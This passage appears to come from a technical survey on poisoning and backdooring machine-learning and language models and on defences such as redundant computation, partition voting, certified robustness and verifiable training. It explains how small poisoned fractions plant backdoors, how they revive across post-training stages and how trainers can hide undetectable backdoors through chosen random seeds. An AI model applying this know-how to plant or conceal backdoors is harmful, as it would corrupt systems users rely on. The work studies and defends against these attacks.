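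Some attacks need no trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001 per cent of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to give harmful medical answers, yet did as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. Accurate documents can contradict this kind of misinformation, so the amount of reliable text on each topic should matter more than for an invented trigger. The researchers also caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content by checking the models' statements against a database of biomedical relationships. This defence depends on having a trustworthy reference for the subject.

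### Clean training and poison at several stages

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, but the effect varies widely. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In the Llama experiments, 100,000 clean examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero if all the poison had come before them. Direct counterexamples worked much faster. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate of its language-switching backdoor to below 30 per cent. That test was artificial because the defenders knew which behaviour to correct. Souly and colleagues say they have not assessed how well their backdoors survive realistic post-training.

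In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested poisoning during post-training on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers, then train it on people's preferences between pairs of answers. They can train on the preferences directly, using a method called DPO, or train a reward model to score answers and then optimise against its scores, using PPO. The researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning that made the model comply with harmful requests. When they poisoned 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2 per cent), the backdoor worked more than 90 per cent of the time. Clean preference training with either method then reduced that rate to nearly zero.

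The backdoor came back when the preference data were poisoned as well. With DPO, poisoning 0.5 per cent of the refusals and no more than 1 per cent of the preference pairs gave a success rate near 100 per cent. With PPO, poisoning 5 per cent of the preference pairs achieved little by itself but revived a backdoor from the first stage. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training had deactivated the backdoor without removing it, and that testing one stage at a time underestimates the danger. In these tests, a single attacker used the same trigger at both stages, which requires access to both datasets. The tests also measured poison as a percentage of the data, so they don't show whether a fixed number of poisoned examples would be enough as the datasets grow.

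In Hu and colleagues' largest model, clean preference training did not remove the backdoor with the ordinary trigger, which worked on 92.0 per cent of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3 per cent after DPO and 92.7 per cent after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Such training may have helped Sanderson and colleagues more because their preference data taught the model to refuse harmful requests, the behaviour the backdoor was meant to override. Little in Hu and colleagues' post-training contradicted the planted command. If that explanation is right, clean training protects best against backdoors whose effects the developer has thought to train against. For other backdoors, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, for example by requiring a person to approve risky commands, but they did not measure how much this would help.

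## Redundant computation and voting across separate models

Krum and the other aggregation rules have to compare gradients computed on different data, and these gradients can differ even when every worker is honest. If the server holds the data itself, it can have several workers compute the same gradient, and any mismatch proves that at least one of them is wrong.

### Majority votes on the same gradient

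In *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018), the server divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1 and gives every worker in a group the same batch of data. It takes the majority answer from each group and adds these answers up. At most f workers are bad in total, so at least f + 1 workers in every group are honest and give identical answers.

Suppose nine workers form three groups, with f = 1. The groups return (3, 3, −50), (−8, −8, −8) and (2, 2, 2). The majority votes are 3, −8 and 2, which add up to −3, the same sum as if all nine workers were honest. A median of the three votes would have ignored the −8 because it is far from the other two, but voting keeps it because all three workers in that group agree. The server never compares gradients from different data, so the heterogeneity bound does not apply. The trained model is identical to one trained without bad workers.

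With only 2f copies, f workers could return one answer and f another, and the server could not tell which was correct. Chen and colleagues prove that any encoding of the gradients needs at least 2f + 1 copies on average. The proof assumes that the server must recover the sum from a single set of answers. If the server can request more answers, f + 1 copies are enough to reveal an error, because at least one comes from an honest worker. The server then needs more copies only when the first ones differ.

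The table gives the seconds per training step for an image classifier, ResNet-152, on 45 workers, five of them bad.

| Method | Computing gradients | Sending them | Combining them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2 | 28 | 0 | 30 |
| DRACO, majority votes | 21 | 39 | 8 | 68 |
| Geometric median | 2 | 40 | 212 | 254 |

DRACO took little more than twice as long as plain averaging, but only because this cluster spent most of its time sending data. The computation itself grew about thirteenfold. On a cluster that spends most of its time computing, tolerating five bad workers would make training take roughly eleven times as long.

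The number of copies also depends on the number of bad workers, not their share. If 1 per cent of 10,000 workers are bad, DRACO needs 201 copies of every gradient, because all 100 bad workers could land in the same group. Random faults require far fewer copies. With three copies and 1 per cent of workers failing independently, about three groups in 10,000 would contain two or more failures. Even then, two faulty workers would rarely return the same wrong answer, so the server would usually detect that it had no majority.

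### When honest data are already redundant

DRACO creates redundancy by copying. Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, study redundancy already in the workers' own data. They prove that, for convex, differentiable losses, a server can find the honest workers' exact optimum if and only if every group of n − 2f honest workers has the same best parameters as all the honest workers together. They call this condition 2f-redundancy, writing t for f.

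Suppose five workers are fitting two parameters, a and b, with f = 1. Each worker's data supply one equation, and its loss is the squared amount by which the parameters violate that equation:

- a = 2
- b = 1
- a + b = 3
- a − b = 1
- a + 2b = 4

Any two of these equations have (2, 1) as their only common solution, so any three workers are enough to find it and the condition holds. If the last worker lies and reports a + 2b = 9, the first four equations still have (2, 1) as their common solution, and no other set of four has one. A single lying worker therefore can't change the answer, even though the workers have quite different data.

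The condition fails if four workers measure a and only the fifth measures b. The other four can't contradict the fifth about b, so it can report any value. In a problem like this, at least 2f + 1 workers need evidence about each parameter, which is also the number of copies DRACO uses. The condition also fails for the earlier example of honest losses (θ − 9)², (θ − 10)² and (θ − 11)² with a fourth, Byzantine worker. Here n − 2f is 2, and the three pairs of honest workers have different optima, at 9.5, 10 and 10.5.

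To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that some point x is ideal for n − 2f honest workers but not for the other f. The f Byzantine workers can then report x as their only ideal point. The server sees n − 2f workers that accept x, f that accept only x, and f that reject it. It cannot rule out that the f workers rejecting x are the Byzantine ones, in which case x would be the right answer.

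Gupta and Vaidya show that redundancy is also sufficient by having the server search for a group of n − f workers and a point that is ideal for every subset of n − 2f workers in that group. Any such group contains at least n − 2f honest workers, and by redundancy their ideal point is the one the server wants. The search is far too slow for large n, but faster methods exist for losses with additional properties.

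*Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) points out that the condition holds trivially when all workers draw their data from the same distribution. This is true of expected losses, but finite samples differ by chance, so the optima of actual datasets rarely coincide. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) describes a looser version that in effect lets the optimum move by up to an approximation parameter ε when the server leaves out some honest workers. In the example with optima at 9, 10 and 11, ε is 0.5.

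If the losses are unrelated but never negative, Gupta and Vaidya can still guarantee what they call weak resilience. The server finds parameters at which the total loss of the honest workers, leaving out up to f of them, is no higher than the lowest possible total for all the honest workers. The guarantee does not limit the loss of those left out, who may well be the only ones with data on a rare subject.

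Replicating computation does not correct poisoned documents, because every copy processes the same documents. It also does not work for data that only one party may see, since a hospital, for example, would have to show its records to 2f other workers. Replication is therefore best suited to a company that trains on its own data and worries about its own machines.

### Silent errors in large training runs

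Companies that train large models do have faulty machines. Ma and colleagues cite Meta's report that silent data corruption caused six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training, and Google's estimate that such corruption affected Gemini's training every week or two. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) traces occasional loss spikes to one faulty processor.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) estimates that about 1,000 chips per million in Google's fleet silently corrupt data, and finds little improvement in recent generations. At that rate, about 16 of 16,384 processors would be bad without further screening. DRACO would need 33 copies of each computation to guarantee the right answer with 16 bad processors. Three copies would catch nearly all independent errors, but would still triple the number of processors to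 49,152.

Quick checks for impossible values may miss a lot of corruption. In the fault simulations of *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), only about 1 per cent of 600 million corrupted values were infinite or "not a number", the markers that software can easily look for. But the average incident corrupted about 24,000 values, so a check that catches one corrupted value in a hundred might still catch a much larger share of incidents.

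*TrainSDC* reduces the extra computation by repeating only part of the work. In its fault-injection tests, the most lasting damage from the forward pass (the computation of the model's output) came from errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which parts of the text the model attends to. These errors barely disturbed the loss at first, so monitoring the loss would probably miss them. TrainSDC therefore computes the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. Most other forward-pass errors cause an abnormal jump in the size of later values, which TrainSDC detects by comparing each worker with the median of the others. In the backward pass, which computes the gradients, it rescales the numbers so that a flipped bit is more likely to shrink a value than to enlarge it. These measures added between 1.65 and 6.76 per cent to the running time for models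 of up to about a billion parameters.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* proposes recomputing the latest training step only when a detector flags a suspicious parameter update. This worked in tests on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, but it doesn't protect against corruption that the detector misses.

Both methods require much less computation than DRACO but provide weaker guarantees. *TrainSDC* assumes that faults are brief, so the same error will not occur in both computations. A damaged chip could produce the same error twice, and detecting that requires running the second computation on another machine.

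Comparing results across machines is also difficult because computers round numbers as they add them, so a different order of additions can give a slightly different total. Ma and colleagues fixed the order of operations and confirmed that all fifteen of their healthy machines gave exactly the same results. Exact agreement may be much harder to achieve among volunteers with different graphics cards. If the server has to accept small differences, a malicious worker can hide small errors among them.

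Surviving f crashes takes f + 1 copies, compared with 2f + 1 to outvote f wrong answers. Fewer are needed because a missing answer is obvious and one surviving copy is enough. *SPARe* (2026) uses redundant gradient computation to survive crashes, in a design for runs on more than 100,000 processors.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

Redundancy can also limit the harm from bad data if each model sees only a small part of the dataset. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, train many classifiers on separate parts and let them vote on each answer:

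1. A fixed function, called a hash, assigns each training example to one of k parts. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding one example never moves another.
2. The developer trains one model on each part, with a procedure that always gives the same model for the same data.
3. For each input, the k models vote and the most popular class wins. A fixed order of classes settles ties.

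Adding or removing an example changes only one part, and therefore at most one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. Suppose 1,000 models classify an image, with 700 votes for "cat", 200 for "dog" and 100 for other classes. After 250 switches, "cat" and "dog" tie at 450 votes each, so the certificate is 250 if "cat" wins ties and 249 if "dog" does. In general, the certificate is half the winner's lead, rounded down, after subtracting one vote from the lead if the runner-up wins ties.

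Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, and the removed and added examples may belong to different parts. The certificate of 250 therefore covers 250 insertions but only 125 alterations. No certificate can exceed k/2, even when the vote is unanimous.

The proof requires no assumption about how the models learn, how many parameters they have or how much honest contributors differ. If honest data differ a lot, the models may disagree more often, which reduces the lead, but the developer can measure the lead for every answer. The developer also needn't start with clean data. If the training set already contains up to 250 poisoned insertions, the clean set is within 250 changes of it, so a model trained on the clean set would have given the same answer.

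The certificate also covers backdoors because it applies to individual answers. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this holds only if the trigger alone does not fool a cleanly trained model.

### The cost in accuracy

The table gives some of Levine and Feizi's results. The last column is the largest number of added or removed images for which at least half of the test answers were both correct and certified.

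| Dataset | Models | Images per model | Accuracy (%) | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9 | 448 |
| MNIST (digits) | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 250 | 200 | 55.7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5 | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 89.2 | 20 |

A model can learn to recognise digits fairly well from a few dozen images, so the vote withstands hundreds of poisoned ones. CIFAR-10 is harder, and using more models there reduced both accuracy and the certificate because the weaker models disagreed more.

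The results improve greatly if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then learn from the full set of unlabelled images, and only the labels have to be split among them. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.0 per cent and the median certificate covered 392 wrong labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by using each example in several models. There may not be room for much more improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs m examples to get an answer right, a training set of N examples can withstand at most on the order of N/m poisoned ones. Partitioning the data and voting with that learner would then be optimal up to a constant factor. The general claim remains unproven, but it fits the difference between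 digits and CIFAR-10.

Splitting the training data among separate models makes rare knowledge the hardest to retain. If only ten honest documents mention an obscure chemical, at most ten of 1,000 models will have been trained on one, and the rest will guess.

Splitting Llama 3's 15.6 trillion training tokens among 1,000 models would give each one 15.6 billion, enough for a model with 780 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Training all 1,000 would take far less computation than training Llama 3 405B. But running them all would involve 780 billion parameters for every token, nearly twice as many as the single large model, and each model would be very weak on its own.

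A certificate of 250 documents would also be small for the open web, where an attacker can easily publish more than 250 pages. The real protection might be much better, because the proof assumes that one poisoned document can take over a model. If it took 250 to take over each model, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, changing 250 votes would take about 62,500 documents, and the attacker would have to get them into the right parts. A developer could also assign documents by website instead of individually, so that the certificate would be measured in hostile websites, however many pages each one published.

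### Voting on text

Classifiers choose from a short list of labels, but two language models can give the same correct answer in different words. If 1,000 models vote on whole answers, each answer might get only one vote. Voting on one token at a time avoids this, but changing an early token also changes the context for every later vote.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) describes a method in which the models vote on one token at a time, with each winner added to the text before the next vote. A passage is only as secure as its least secure token. The models can also vote on short phrases, which is faster, but longer phrases split the vote more.

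Their main new idea is a certificate against a particular harmful output. A poisoned answer that begins "To clean" instead of "You should clean" matters little unless it goes on to recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. Suppose 100 models vote on the next word, with 45 votes for "water", 40 for "soap", none for "ammonia" and the other 15 scattered. Three switched votes could make "soap" win, so the guarantee against any change covers only two poisoned examples. To make "ammonia" beat both leading words, the attacker has to switch 29 of their votes to it, so the guarantee against "ammonia" covers 28 poisoned examples.

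Ghitu and Wicker tested both guarantees on preference training with DPO, using 20 models for each experiment. For OLMo-1B, which has a billion parameters, the basic method certified an average of 6.1 tokens against any change if one preference pair was poisoned, and 0.5 tokens if nine were. Against a specified harmful answer, the averages were 20.8 and 9.2 tokens. If the attacker has to spread the same nine poisoned pairs over a batch of 100 prompts, the 9.2 average rises to 22.9, but the higher figure does not apply to an attacker who targets only one prompt.

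Voting protected against an actual attack better than the certificates could guarantee. When Ghitu and Wicker altered 10 per cent of the preference data using an attack from earlier work, the attack's highest success rate fell from 48.9 per cent against a single model to 5.7 per cent against the vote. No certificate applies here, because that much poisoned data could reach all 20 models. An attack designed to defeat the vote might succeed more often.

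The largest certificates came from a task in which an agent had to choose the right one of 150 software tools. The researchers split 50,000 examples among 500 copies of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct and fine-tuned each copy on its 100 examples. The median certificate covered 249 added or removed examples, which is 0.5 per cent of the dataset and almost the maximum possible. Accuracy without an attack was 67 per cent, compared with 40 per cent before fine-tuning. Running the 500 models in turn on one processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Enough processors working in parallel could restore the original speed, but they would still have to run all 500 models for each answer.

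These certificates cover only the data used in fine-tuning. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could control every vote.

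## Backdoors planted by the trainer, and proofs of how a model was trained

Robust aggregation and voting protect an honest trainer from dishonest contributors, but they don't protect against a dishonest trainer, who can announce a rule and then ignore it. A trainer also has better ways to plant a backdoor than someone who can only add documents to the data, because the trainer sets the parameters directly.

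*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on applications it kept back. But the company might build the model so that a tiny change to any application, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested, gets the loan approved. It could then sell these changes to applicants. Finding the right change requires a secret key, so the bank is very unlikely to come across one by chance.

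### What "undetectable" means

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish a model that contains it from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Goldwasser and colleagues prove different results depending on how much of the model the tester can see.

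| What the tester sees | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for inputs of the tester's choice | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| All parameters and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of cosine units (random Fourier features) | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| All parameters and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and random first-layer weights | Sparse PCA is hard |

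A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on such functions. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular grid with many dimensions, and they underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Sparse PCA involves finding a hidden direction, defined by only a few of many variables, along which data vary more than noise alone would explain. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist or that the other two problems are hard, but cryptographers would be astonished if one-way functions did not exist.

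A tester who can only query the model cannot find an input on which it differs from the original. Seeing altered applications doesn't help the tester alter new ones. But a tester who can read the parameters might notice the added mechanism, because this theorem doesn't guarantee that it is hidden. The results for cosine and ReLU networks do guarantee this, even if the trainer also reveals the random numbers used in training.

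Those networks have a single hidden layer, so they are far simpler than a language model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers networks of any depth under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. This backdoor instead lets the trainer find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, even a test with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, in telling a backdoored model from an honest one. For an input of a million numbers compressed to 100, that is about 0.01. A test with unlimited computing power could find such pairs of inputs, but honest models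 have them too.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in the 2022 result for cosine networks, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work at least as well as the trainer's. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives the trainer no advantage over others. They describe a 2024 extension to language models that relies on a form of program obfuscation far too slow for practical use and requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated programs.

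### Why testing cannot certify a model

Suppose the bank has an efficient test that accepts 99 per cent of honestly trained models. The test must also accept about 99 per cent of backdoored models, because a much lower rate would distinguish the two kinds, and the theorem shows that no efficient test can do that. So no efficient test of the finished model can certify that it is free of these backdoors, unless the test also rejects nearly all honest models of the same kind.

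This also limits proofs of robustness, which guarantee that small changes to an input cannot change the answer. If an honest network of one of these kinds is robust, a backdoored network can look identical to it to any efficient observer, even though some small change to each input would change the backdoored network's answer. An efficient method that never certified the backdoored network would almost always fail to certify the honest one.

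Further training does not always remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) prove that a trainer can rewrite any network, including a backdoored one, as a slightly larger network that gives the same outputs and that gradient descent leaves unchanged, whatever the loss. A client who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that the parameters had not changed. The paper leaves open whether the backdoors hidden from a tester who sees the parameters can also survive further training.

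An attacker who can only poison data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose secret rule for recognising a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. If 250 labelled examples are enough to teach the model the rule, a defender with 250 similar examples can run the same training procedure and learn it too. In tests, four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters could not learn a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, so the attacker could not use it to plant a backdoor and the defender could not learn it either. However, the defender needs examples of triggers, which access to the model's parameters does not provide.

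### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see.

The user can get around a backdoor by asking the model about random inputs and combining its answers. Suppose the right answer to any input x is 3x, with all numbers taken modulo 1,000, and the model is correct on 99 per cent of inputs but has a backdoor at 20. To find the answer for 20, the user picks a random number, such as 700, and asks about 720 and 700. The correct answers are 160 and 100, and their difference is 60, the right answer for 20. Each question on its own is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 inputs, so each has a 1 per cent chance of a wrong answer, and the difference is right at least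 98 per cent of the time. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

This works only because the correct answers follow a simple pattern that connects different inputs. The 2024 paper covers three cases:

- If the true labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees, the method produces an entire clean model.
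- If they are close to a linear function, it produces a clean answer for one input at a time.
- If they are close to a polynomial, it again cleans one answer at a time.

The assumptions are about the world, so the trainer can build the model however it likes as long as the model is accurate on average. The clean answer is guaranteed only to be about the same whether or not there was a backdoor, so it may still be wrong for some inputs. Nobody knows of a comparable pattern in the correct answers to questions put to a language model.

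The 2022 paper offers a simpler defence, which averages the model's answers over small random changes to the input. This works only if the correct answers vary smoothly with the input and the user knows roughly how large a change the attacker needs. But a trainer who knows how much noise the user will add can plant a backdoor that needs a larger change, or corrupt the answers for all inputs near a chosen one.

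### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Even if a user can't inspect a model for backdoors, it may be possible to notice that a particular input is suspicious. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an honest function from a known class.
2. Chance selects an input from that distribution to be the trigger.
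3. The attacker picks another function from the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the honest function on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description and can sample more inputs. The trigger must be random, because no defence could be guaranteed if the attacker chose it.

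With unlimited computing time, how well a defence can work depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of yes and no. The best possible defence fails with a probability of order ε times the VC dimension, up to the point where it is no better than guessing. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the probability of failure is about 0.001. The VC dimension of neural networks generally grows with the number of parameters. With a VC dimension of a trillion, the guarantee is no better than guessing unless the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a trillion. Size therefore weakens this guarantee, as the 2022 argument about large models would suggest, although the bound is for the worst function in the class.

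Efficient defence is harder. Christiano and colleagues prove that it is possible for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples, but not for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits, if one-way functions exist and programs can be efficiently obfuscated. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence works for all large networks. This leaves open whether one could work for the networks people actually train.

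Decision trees show how a defence can succeed by examining a model's structure. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves, each giving an answer after a series of yes/no questions, and all inputs are equally likely. A leaf that takes 20 or more questions to reach covers at most one input in a million, so a random input has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching any such leaf. A backdoor that affects at most one input in a trillion has to use a leaf about that deep, in either the honest tree or the altered one. The defender can therefore flag every input that takes 20 or more questions. A similar check for a language model would have to recognise when an input uses a rarely used part of the network, and nobody has proved that this can work.

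### Checking the training run

A client who can't certify the finished model can try to check how the trainer produced it. The trainer first publishes hashes of the dataset, the program and the starting parameters. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash, so publishing it commits the trainer to the file without revealing the contents.

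The check that needs the least computation is proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. The trainer regularly saves the parameters and records which data it used between saves. A verifier with access to the data repeats some stretches of training, usually those in which the parameters changed most, and checks that the results are close to the saved ones. The verifier has to allow for small numerical differences, and several research groups have used this allowance to forge records that pass. The saved parameters also take up a lot of storage. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports a figure of 2.78 gigabytes per step for the small language model GPT-2 if the trainer saves every step.

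### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof of training gives much stronger assurance. The trainer commits to the data and parameters, then produces a proof that it correctly computed the model's outputs, the gradients and the new parameters in a training step. Anybody can check the proof quickly. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the checker learns nothing about the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which auditors can later ask further questions about the committed data and model, and get answers with proofs.

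Producing the proof is the slow part. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system called Kaizen needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier (Srivastava and colleagues give 22 minutes). The version tested had about 10 million parameters and processed 16 images per step. At 882 seconds each, 10,000 steps would take 102 days. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) estimates that producing such proofs takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work being proved.

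Proving how a model was trained takes less computation if the trainer freezes an existing model and trains only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step, and a laptop could check the combined proof for 10,000 steps in about 0.13 seconds. *ReplayAudit* (2026) lists 122 to 249 seconds per step for another system, VeriLoRA. These proofs don't cover how the frozen model was trained, so they offer no protection if its original trainer planted a backdoor in it.

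Proving less also saves work. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a committed model reaches a claimed loss on inputs an auditor has chosen, and the work this takes doesn't depend on the number of training steps. Such a proof would expose a company that charged for training it hadn't done, but not an undetectable backdoor, because a backdoored model does just as well on an auditor's inputs. Other proofs show that the trainer clipped the gradients and added the noise that differential privacy requires, but *zkLLMPoT* cites 100 hours for one such proof on small images.

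### Repeating the run and settling disputes

Having somebody else repeat the training takes much less computation. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, the trainer hashes the model's parameters at regular checkpoints and arranges the hashes in a tree, where each higher hash is computed from the two below it. The top hash therefore commits the trainer to every checkpoint. An auditor chosen by the client trains the same model on the same data and builds its own tree. If the top hashes match, the trainer followed the procedure.

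If they differ, the auditor has to show where the trainer went wrong, since the auditor could be the one at fault. The trainer and auditor compare hashes further down the tree, following the branch that contains the first difference. With 1,024 checkpoints, ten comparisons lead to two neighbouring checkpoints, the last one they agree on and the first one they don't. A judge can then repeat only the training between those two checkpoints. The client needs only one honest auditor to expose a trainer whose parameters differ from the correct ones.

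Arun and colleagues, mostly at Gensyn, a company building a network of untrusted processors, reduce the judge's work further. The client gives the same job to two or more providers. If the results differ, the providers find the first training step on which they disagree, then the first operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The client repeats only this operation. A provider that saves 20 checkpoints at every level of the search has to repeat less than 6 per cent of its training.

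The client gets the right result if at least one provider is honest. Two providers are therefore enough when one is dishonest, whereas majority voting requires three. But if all the providers report the same wrong result, there is no dispute to reveal the error.

| Method | Largest training task tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Single steps of a 10-million-parameter image classifier | About 15 minutes per step |
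| Srivastava and colleagues | Fine-tuning GPT-2, with 117 million parameters | 1.2 to 1.4 times the normal time for the trainer, 1.3 to 1.7 times for the auditor |
| Arun and colleagues | Training an adapter for Llama 8B, with 8 billion parameters | 2.26 times the normal time for each provider |

With two providers, the total cost for Llama 8B is about 4.5 times that of ordinary training, which may be acceptable for an important model of this size. For a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, even one full repetition would be a large expense, and few organisations would have the machines to do it.

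Secure processors are a possible alternative because they can sign a statement of which program they ran, so nobody has to rerun it. Srivastava and colleagues warn that if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one processor, clients lose all security guarantees.

### Why honest machines disagree

Comparing hashes works only if honest machines get exactly the same result, because changing one digit of one parameter gives a completely different hash. Ordinary training doesn't meet this condition, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different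 types of processor split them differently. The discrepancies are tiny at first, but over many training steps they can produce noticeably different models.

Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer and the auditor both calculate with extra digits and then round, which removes most discrepancies. The two can still disagree on values near a rounding boundary. If the trainer gets 2.4999 and the auditor gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way. The auditor needed these records only about 20 to 25 times per step, but the trainer can't tell in advance which ones the auditor will need, so the records took up about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2.

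This gives a dishonest trainer a little freedom. With 20 values near a boundary, it could choose among about a million slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this freedom isn't enough to plant a backdoor of the trainer's choice, since the data and settings stay fixed, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

Arun and colleagues avoid the problem by making every machine add numbers in the same order. This accounts for most of the extra time in their tests, because it prevents processors from using their fastest methods. Their software also supports training only on a single processor, in 32-bit arithmetic. Large runs often use fewer bits, and they combine results from thousands of processors, so they would also need a fixed order for combining those results.

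### Random numbers chosen by the trainer

A trainer can follow the agreed program exactly, on the agreed data, and still plant a backdoor. In the 2022 results for cosine and ReLU networks, and in those of Bogdanov and colleagues, the dishonest trainer changes only the random numbers that set the first layer. An auditor who reruns the training with those numbers will get the same backdoored model and approve it.

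Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) list three remedies. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them correctly, or several parties can generate them together. For example, the client and the trainer could each pick a number from 0 to 99 and publish a commitment to it before either reveals it. They then add the two numbers and keep the last two digits, so 31 and 88 give 19. The result is random as long as at least one of them chose at random, since neither could change its number after seeing the other's. A real system would use much longer numbers and generate all the other random numbers from the result.

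Letting the trainer pick this starting number, or seed, would be risky even with a trustworthy generator, because the trainer could try a million seeds and keep the one that best suits its purposes. The same risk applies to the order of the training examples, which is also usually random. In the scheme of Arun and colleagues, the client specifies the starting parameters and the data, which prevents this kind of selection if the client draws the parameters itself.

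All of these methods assume that the client knows what the trainer should do. A bank that hires a company for its expertise lets the company design the model and perhaps choose the data, so there is no agreed training program to check against. Goldwasser and colleagues call this case considerably harder and leave it open. People who use a commercial language model are in much the same position, unless the developer publishes its training program and lets somebody audit the training run.

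### A training run open to strangers

In 2025, Prime Intellect, a company that organises training on other people's computers, trained a reasoning model called INTELLECT-2. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes three roles:

- Inference workers ran the current model and sent in its attempts. The run was open to outside volunteers, and consumer graphics cards were powerful enough.
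- Validators checked that these attempts really came from the current model.
- Training workers combined the approved attempts, updated the parameters and sent out the new version.

This division avoids much of the problem that robust aggregation is meant to solve. Strangers send text rather than gradients, so they cannot push the parameters in any direction they like. A validator can check text much faster than a worker can write it, because the model can process a finished text all at once but has to write it one token at a time. The check uses a kind of hash that gives similar results for similar calculations, so it tolerates the small differences between graphics cards. That tolerance also leaves some room for cheating, as it did in proof-of-learning.

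A worker can mislead the system with valid attempts by running the model 100 times and sending in only the attempts that suit it. Each one passes a check of where it came from. To prevent this, the system has to fix the worker's random choices in advance, just as a client has to fix a trainer's.

The checks on the attempts don't cover the validators or the training workers. Whoever ran the training workers could have changed the parameters at will, so the model's users have to trust them, as well as the developers of the existing model the run started from. In the run by Lidin and colleagues, by contrast, strangers computed the updates, which spread more of the work but left the developers to rely on screening.

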